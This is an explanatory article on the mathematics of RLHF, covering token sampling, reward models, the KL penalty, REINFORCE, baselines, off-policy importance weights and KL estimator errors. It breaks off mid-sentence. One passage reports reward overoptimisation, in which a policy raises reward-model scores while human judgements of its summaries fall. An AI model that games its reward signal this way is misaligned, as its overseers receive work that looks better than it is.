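# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback trains on sampled responses, and how the credit assignment problem arises

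## How a language model writes text and how RLHF scores it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary covers the main point. People compare outputs, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second network scores highly.

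In 2017 researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to language models, and it became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI credited it in announcing ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers also use reinforcement learning, with much the same algorithms, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Because of the way a language model writes, in both settings it learns from text it has sampled itself, and each response usually gets only one score.

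### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

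$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to one.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a worked example with a vocabulary of three tokens. The text so far is "The dog chased".

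| Next token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability, $T=1$ | Probability, $T=0.5$ | Probability, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.659 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| ball | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.242 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The paper rounds 0.86 up to about 0.90. The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the most likely token instead of spread across the others.

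The model now chooses one token by a random draw. The computer can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and write "cat" if the number is below 0.659, "ball" if it is between 0.659 and 0.901, and "car" otherwise. About one time in three, the text continues with a token that isn't the most probable one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the common ways to make the choice less random: always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), drawing only from the $k$ most probable (top-$k$), or drawing from the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold (top-$p$).

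The new token joins the text, the model computes fresh logits for the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. This is autoregressive generation. It gives a simple formula for the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

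The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. If "cat" has probability 0.659 and the end-of-sequence token after it has probability 0.5, the response "cat" has probability $0.659 \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$. Researchers mostly work with logarithms, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. In this example the sum is $-0.42 - 0.69 = -1.11$. Logs also keep the numbers manageable, since a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion.

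The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. A video game or a robot's surroundings may respond unpredictably to an action, but in plain text generation the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness therefore comes from the model's sampling of tokens.

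### The three stages

Most accounts of RLHF start from OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI began with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human data.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained the model to give those responses high probability, token by token. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
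2. **Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the model, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the preferences.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On a further 31,000 prompts the model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. Nobody labelled anything at this stage.

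*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives two reasons not to stop training after the example responses. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and tone or harmlessness rarely comes down to a single correct response. Supervised fine-tuning also has limits that follow from its mathematics. The extra stages made a large difference at the time, with labelers preferring the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

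Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs, followed by a smaller round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of the computing power.

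### From comparisons to a score

A comparison says which of two responses a person preferred, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

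$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public set of human ratings. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma"; another's names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a caution that political positions change. The person prefers the second. Training on this pair adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which falls as the preferred answer's score, $r(x,y_w)$, rises relative to the other's, $r(x,y_l)$. Both answers are already fixed text, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The person may have cared about the correct name, the caution, or both, but the label records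 only which answer they preferred.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example responses averaged zero. The labels are also noisy. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

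The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer, which produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, has been replaced by a small linear layer. This new layer computes a single number from the network's internal state at the last token of the response, when the network has processed the whole response.

### The objective and its KL penalty

With the reward model in place, the last stage looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

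$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | the weights of the language model in training |
| $x \sim \mathcal{D}$ | a prompt drawn from a fixed collection |
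| $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ | a response that the current model samples for that prompt |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | an average in which each case counts in proportion to its probability |
| $r_\phi(x,y)$ | the reward model's score for the response; its own weights $\phi$ normally stay fixed here |
| $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning |
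| $\beta$ | a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference model |

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

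In the three-token example, suppose the reference model gave "cat", "ball" and "car" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the trained model writes "cat", the log ratio is $\log(0.659/0.4) = 0.50$. If it writes "ball", the log ratio is $-0.50$, so the penalty on a single draw can be negative and slightly increase the reward. The divergence is the average log ratio over all three tokens, weighted by the trained model's probabilities. Here it is 0.14, and it is never negative.

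The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement and was fitted to a limited set of responses. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for it: it keeps the policy's choices varied, it keeps responses within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their writing tasks it kept the text coherent while the reward model scored only style. A year later, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provided evidence for the second reason. It compared summarisers trained with penalties of different strengths by asking people to judge their summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

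The divergence is taken in the direction that averages over what the trained model writes, so it heavily penalizes text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. It penalizes the trained model much less for merely no longer producing some of what the reference model would have written.

Lambert derives a formula for the best policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The formula doesn't give the model weights that would produce this policy, and computing the actual probabilities would require a sum over every possible response.

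In *Lecture 3*, Lambert calls the penalty critical when a learned reward model scores the responses, but notes that developers often weaken or drop it when a program checks the answers, because this check leaves less to exploit.

### An average over the model's own writing

In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed and the weights only change how probable it is. $J(\theta)$ is an average over responses the model writes, so changing the weights also changes which responses the reward model scores. Developers can't compute this average by scoring every possible response, because there are too many. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of just 24 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows roughly $10^{113}$ of those. Developers therefore estimate the average by sampling some responses, scoring them and taking the mean.

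That is enough to estimate the average reward. Training also needs the gradient of that average, which gives the direction to change each weight to increase it. Neural networks normally get their gradients from backpropagation, which works backwards from the final number through every operation that produced it. Whether that works here depends on which step between the weights and the reward one considers, and explanations of RLHF often fail to distinguish three of these steps.

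Backpropagation cannot pass through a human judgement, because it has no derivative. Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives this as the reason for using reinforcement learning, but in the standard recipe no person scores anything during the reinforcement learning stage.

The **reward model** can be differentiated. It is a neural network, and it converts each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. Backpropagation can work out exactly how the score would respond to a small change in any of those numbers. (A program that tests code or checks a final answer generally offers no such derivative, so there the scorer is an obstacle as well.)

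Backpropagating through the **choice of a token** gives no useful gradient, because the score of a sampled response is flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps. Suppose the random number was 0.3 and the model wrote "cat". Raising the logit of "cat" from 2.0 to 2.01 raises its probability from 0.659 to 0.661, but 0.3 still gives "cat", so the response and its score stay the same. If the random number had been 0.66, the same change would have switched the word from "ball" to "cat" and the score would have jumped. The expected reward, however, changes smoothly, rising from 0.659 to 0.661 if "cat" scores 1 and the other two words score 0. It therefore has a gradient, but this must be estimated from samples that do not individually have one. The standard method is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE.

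A gradient for the whole response doesn't identify which tokens were responsible for the score. The reward model in the 2020 summarisation work scored only entire summaries, and that remains the usual arrangement, although some developers train models that score intermediate steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, which applies a KL penalty to each token for drifting from the reference model and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. In a 300-token answer with a score of 1.8, the last token receives the 1.8 and the other 299 receive only their KL penalties. The last token is often just the end-of-sequence marker, so the score's position doesn't indicate what made the answer good or bad.

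The credit assignment problem is working out each token's share of the reward. Value and advantage are used to do this by comparing the expected reward before and after a given token. The problem grows with the length of the task. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is about agents that alternate between writing, calling tools and reading the results over many turns. Its setup also gives a single reward at the end of the interaction and zero for every token before the last.

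## The mathematics of training on sampled tokens

A model that writes one token, chosen from two, is enough to show where backpropagation fails. Token a starts with probability 0.2 and earns a reward of 1, while token b starts with probability 0.8 and earns 0. A single weight, the logit $z$, sets the probability of a as $p = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so $z$ starts at about $-1.39$.

To choose, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes a if $u < p$. The reward is then

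$$R(z,u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u < \sigma(z) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a fixed $u$, this is a step function of $z$, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation differentiates the computation for the draw that occurred, so it returns zero for practically every draw, and averaging over more draws still gives zero.

The expected reward, however, is $1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Raising $z$ by 0.01 increases $p$ to about 0.2016. Draws between 0.2 and 0.2016, about one in 625, now give a instead of b, raising the reward from 0 to 1. The average gain is 0.0016, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.16. The whole gradient comes from these rare switches, which a derivative taken at one fixed draw misses. A developer could look for them by changing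 a weight slightly and sampling again, but a model with billions of weights would need a separate measurement for each weight.

A differentiable reward model does not solve this. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that backpropagating through a random number generator generally fails for a two-way choice. Suppose $y = 1$ stands for option a and $y = 0$ for option b. One reward network computes $y$ and another computes $y^2$. Both give a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, so the expected reward is $p$, the probability of a, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. But the derivative with respect to $y$ averages 1 for the first network and $2p = 0.4$ for the second. The averages differ because these derivatives depend on how each network scores values between 0 and 1, which the model never produces.

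A draw from a normal distribution can be written as the mean plus the standard deviation times a separate noise term. The draw therefore varies smoothly with both parameters, and Williams showed that derivatives can pass through it. A sampled token does not vary smoothly with the model's parameters, although Gumbel-softmax and straight-through methods provide approximate gradients.

### The score-function estimator

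For a given prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every possible response, and so is its gradient:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum involves no randomness, and backpropagation can differentiate each $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ because it is a product of softmax probabilities. In the two-option example, the sum has only two terms, $1 \times 0.16$ and $0 \times (-0.16)$, so a single calculation gives the correct gradient. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has $50{,}000^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{470}$.

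When a sum is too long to compute, the usual remedy is to sample some of its terms. Sampling from the model estimates sums of the form $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \times (\text{something})$, because the model produces each response with exactly that probability. The gradient has $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ where $\pi_\theta$ should be, but multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta$ puts it into the right form:

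$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\; \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the rule that the derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$. To estimate the gradient, a developer samples a response, scores it, computes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplies the two and averages over many responses. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each sample contributes

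$$r(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the same reward multiplies every token's term, which adds noise of its own.

The gradient formula uses the value of the reward but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a neural network, a program that runs tests, or a person. Backpropagation can still compute the gradient of the response's log-probability, because a sampled response is fixed text and its log-probability is a differentiable function of the model's weights.

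Williams proved that this procedure gives the right gradient on average and named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE. His paper also covers a network that makes a series of choices and receives one reward at the end, as a language model does in RLHF. The method is also called the score-function estimator, because statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score, a different quantity from the reward model's score.

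In the example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1 - p = 0.8$ if the model writes a, and $-p = -0.2$ if it writes b.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | | | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.32 | 0.24 |

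For a model with one weight and two possible outputs, the mean of the gradient estimates is the correct 0.16, although neither output gives that estimate. Without a baseline, the standard deviation is twice the gradient, so it takes 400 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

### Baselines

The last column of the table shows the effect of subtracting the average reward, 0.2, from each reward before multiplying. The mean stays at 0.16 and the standard deviation falls to 0.24, so 225 samples now estimate the mean as precisely as 400 did before.

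To show that a baseline $b$ never changes the mean, it is enough to show that the subtracted part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof takes $b$ outside the sum, which is allowed only if $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled response, though it may depend on the prompt. A baseline equal to each response's own reward would make every gradient estimate zero and stop learning. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) uses a running success rate for each prompt as the baseline, and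 updates it with a new result only after using the old value to compute the gradient. Group baselines such as GRPO's instead average the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

Baselines matter more than the example suggests, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. If both rewards were ten points higher, at 11 and 10, the best policy and the true gradient would be the same. But without a baseline, nearly every update would make the sampled response more likely. The standard deviation would be 4.32 instead of 0.32, and the same precision would require 72,900 samples.

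Xu and Ding describe the expected reward as the baseline that minimises the noise. That isn't true in general, as Williams had already noted. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, give a formula that, for samples from the current model, reduces to an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to the squared length of its log-probability gradient. In the two-option example this gives

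$$b^* = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8^2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 \times 0}{0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2} = 0.8$$

With a baseline of 0.8, both options give an estimate of exactly 0.16 and the noise disappears. It cancels completely only because there are just two options and one weight. In larger problems, the gain over the plain average may be modest. Williams reports that early simulations found only a slight improvement in speed.

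### Samples from the current model

The derivation weights each response by $\pi_\theta$, the probability that the current model gives it. Responses from another source are weighted differently. If an older version of the model, which gave both options a probability of 0.5, wrote the samples, the average estimate is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ instead of 0.16. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 then changes the average to 0.34, whereas it would leave the average unchanged if the current model had written the samples.

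In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when training continues on such responses without a correction. With rewards of 1 and −1, training lowers the log-probability of each bad response in the stored data, and it can do so indefinitely because a log-probability has no lower limit. In on-policy training, where the current model writes the samples, a response stops appearing as it becomes improbable, but in stored data it appears as often as before. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems this way, accuracy dropped substantially as the model moved away from the one that had written the data.

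Importance weights correct the mismatch. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the samples, then for any quantity $f$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\, w(y)\, f(y) \,\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

provided that $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi_\theta$ can. In the example, option a gets a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and option b gets 1.6. The average estimate is then $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the baseline is neutral again.

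For a whole response, the weight is a product of one ratio per token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the current model gives every token in a response a probability 1% higher than the old one did, each ratio is 1.01. Over 10 tokens the weight is about 1.10. Over 1,000 tokens it is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and that one response would outweigh all the others in its batch.

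That is an extreme case, because in practice some ratios are above 1 and others below. If each ratio were 1.01 or 0.99 with equal chance, most weights for a 1,000-token response would lie between about 0.7 and 1.3, which is harmless. But if the ratios were 1.1 or 0.9, the typical weight would be about 0.007, while the average would still be 1. Most responses would contribute almost nothing to the estimate, and a few very rare ones would determine most of it.

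Huang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one response has a weight of 10 and the other three have weights of 1, it falls to 1.6.

### Cheaper corrections and their errors

Developers usually avoid the full product. A common alternative multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own ratio only. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify it as a first-order approximation. Write each ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. When the $\delta_t$ are small,

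$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is the one with separate token ratios. For 10 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the approximation gives 1.10, which is nearly exact. For 1,000 tokens it gives 11 instead of 21,000.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that the token ratio corrects the choice of each token given the stored text before it, but not the distribution of that text, which still comes from the old model. The paper proves an upper limit on the resulting error in the expected reward. For a fixed average divergence per token, the limit grows with the square of the response length, so doubling the length quadruples the limit. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the gap between the two gradients by a factor of $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios. This factor is about 0.1 for the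 10-token response and 21,000 for the 1,000-token one.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token and ignores later ones. This corrects for the earlier text and is less noisy than the full product, but the reward still reflects a continuation that the old model wrote.

Even rollouts from the newest weights need some correction. Zheng and colleagues note that developers use different programs to generate text and compute gradients, and that the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, because the two programs may select different parts. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model of this type, training was most stable with fresh samples and token-level importance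 weights. When the team split each batch of responses into several updates, so that later updates used older samples, it also had to limit the size of policy changes and fix which parts of the model handled each token.

### What slightly old rollouts cost

Developers accept old rollouts because waiting for new ones is slow. A few responses in each batch run much longer than the rest, and processors sit idle until they finish. Asynchronous training lets generation and weight updates run at the same time. Huang and colleagues report that this has made earlier systems up to three times faster. The rollouts are then some number of updates out of date.

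A small delay may do very little harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes one such system, compared responses that finished one weight update late with those that finished on time. The late responses solved 55.6% of their problems, and the on-time ones solved 58.9%. Hard problems need longer responses, which are more likely to still be running when an update arrives, and the gap vanished when problems of equal difficulty were compared. This is good evidence that the late responses were no worse as answers, but it doesn't measure how much they distorted the gradient.

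Longer delays between sampling and training clearly hurt performance. *GAC* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on rollouts 16 updates old and tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks. Training on fresh rollouts averaged 53.8%. Existing methods designed for old data scored 4 to 5 points lower, while the paper's correction reached 53.7%. With rollouts 32 updates old, ordinary GRPO collapsed.

Huang and colleagues studied one collapse in detail, training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with rollouts 10 updates old and full-response importance weights capped at 8. The effective sample size shrank first, then the model diverged abruptly from the one that generated the rollouts, and reward and test accuracy fell. In a task with long contexts and several rounds of tool use, training with capped weights collapsed at a delay of only two updates, which is consistent with the way the ratios compound with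 length. Their remedy takes smaller steps when the effective sample size falls and adds the noise-minimising baseline. With it, the tool-use run matched the best accuracy of fresh-sample training in about 42 hours instead of 105. The safe age for a rollout therefore depends on how fast the model is changing, how long the responses are and which correction the developer uses.

### The gradient of the KL penalty

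The KL penalty is also an average over responses that the model samples. What it averages is the log ratio $k(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Unlike the reward, $k(y)$ depends on the weights directly, so a programmer can compute it on sampled text and have the software differentiate it. The result looks reasonable and is wrong. The weights affect the average both through $k$ and through which responses the model writes, and the product rule gives a term for each:

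$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Differentiating $k$ on sampled text gives only the $\nabla_\theta k$ term of the penalty's gradient. Because the reference model is fixed, $\nabla_\theta k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero by the proof about baselines. The whole gradient of the penalty is therefore in the other term, the score-function estimator with $k(y)$ in place of the reward.

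*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports the mistake in several open-source projects and papers. It also examines K3, a popular alternative to $k$, which is itself known as K1. With $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, K3 is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$. It has the same average as K1, is never negative and is usually less noisy. However, its derivative averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which penalises different things.

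Penalising each token separately causes a further error in sequences, because it ignores how an early token can lead to text on which the two models disagree strongly. The full gradient for a token includes the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. It can omit the log-ratios of earlier tokens, because they are already fixed when the model draws the token and so act as a baseline.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these choices matter in training. It compared K1 and K3, each placed either in the reward or in the loss. Placing the estimate in the reward means subtracting it from the reward as a plain number and applying the score-function estimator. Placing it in the loss means adding it to the function that the software differentiates. The usual PPO recipe for RLHF puts the penalty in the reward, while GRPO popularised K3 in the loss.

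In the two-option example, suppose the reference model gives both options a probability of 0.5, while the trained model still gives option $a$ only 0.2. The true gradient of the penalty with respect to $z$ is −0.22. Training moves against this gradient, so the penalty raises $z$ and moves the model back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Position | Average gradient in the two-option example | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
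|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | −0.22 (correct) | stable, best test results |
| K1 | loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 | reward | +0.08 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | −0.30 | stable, lower test results |

K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here, so the "penalty" would push the model further from the reference.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. The models sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each problem, and the penalty strength $\beta$ was set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. K1 in the loss should on average act like no penalty. Some runs behaved that way, but others became unstable, probably because a term that averages to zero still adds noise. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed at every penalty strength.

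The team compared the two remaining options, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, on two mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With K1 in the reward, Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$ scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on the science questions than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. To check whether K1 was simply the better estimator, regardless of its gradient, the team also put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule and makes the gradient correct. In a shorter run with Qwen, this also beat K3 in the loss alone.

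Shah and colleagues could not explain the advantage by how varied the model's output was or how far the model had drifted. A correct penalty also isn't necessarily useful. Stronger penalties lowered performance throughout, and in a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code, the run with no penalty did best. The penalty helped more with old rollouts. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised training that was otherwise unstable, even though neither gradient is exactly right with old samples.

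The effect of the error also depends on how far the model moves. Tang and Munos found almost no difference between using the correct K1 gradient and putting K3 in the loss when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model that stayed close to its reference. The difference was large when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models began far apart, and training with K3 in the loss made little progress.

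### Whether sampling is necessary

Part of the sampling can be avoided. At each position the model has already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so we can calculate the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exactly, although the text leading up to that position is still sampled. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this exact calculation to make estimates of the overall KL divergence and its gradient less noisy.

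In principle one could do without samples altogether. Let $V(x, y_{\le t})$ be the value of an unfinished response, meaning the expected final reward given the text so far. It is the average of the values one token later:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\; V(x, y_{\le t}, v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the value of a finished response is its reward. Working backwards from the finished responses by dynamic programming gives the exact expected reward for the prompt. Every step is a sum of products of softmax probabilities, so backpropagation through the whole calculation would give the exact gradient without sampling.

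The method is practical when many different texts lead to the same situation. Shah and colleagues built a small model to check their estimators against a true gradient. It writes sequences of zeros and ones, and the chance of a one depends only on how many ones came before. There are about $10^{30}$ such sequences of length 100, but only 5,050 combinations of position and count, which a computer can work through almost instantly. A transformer's next-token probabilities, however, depend on the entire preceding text, so in general no two texts can share an entry, and the calculation is as long as the original sum over $10^{470}$ responses.

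Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through a sampled response because tokens are discrete, but this doesn't make sampling mathematically necessary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a developer could score every possible one-token answer and compute the gradient of expected reward exactly. For responses of ordinary length, that calculation would take far too long, so sampling is the practical way to estimate the gradient.

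## The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) never has to differentiate through a sampled token, because its training text already exists. Let $p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the demonstrators, the people or models who supply the examples, answer prompt $x$ with response $y$. The loss that SFT minimises and the expected reward that reinforcement learning maximises (without its KL penalty) are

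$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_{\text{demo}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The SFT loss contains neither the reward nor any response that the model writes. The directions in which training moves the weights differ in the same two places:

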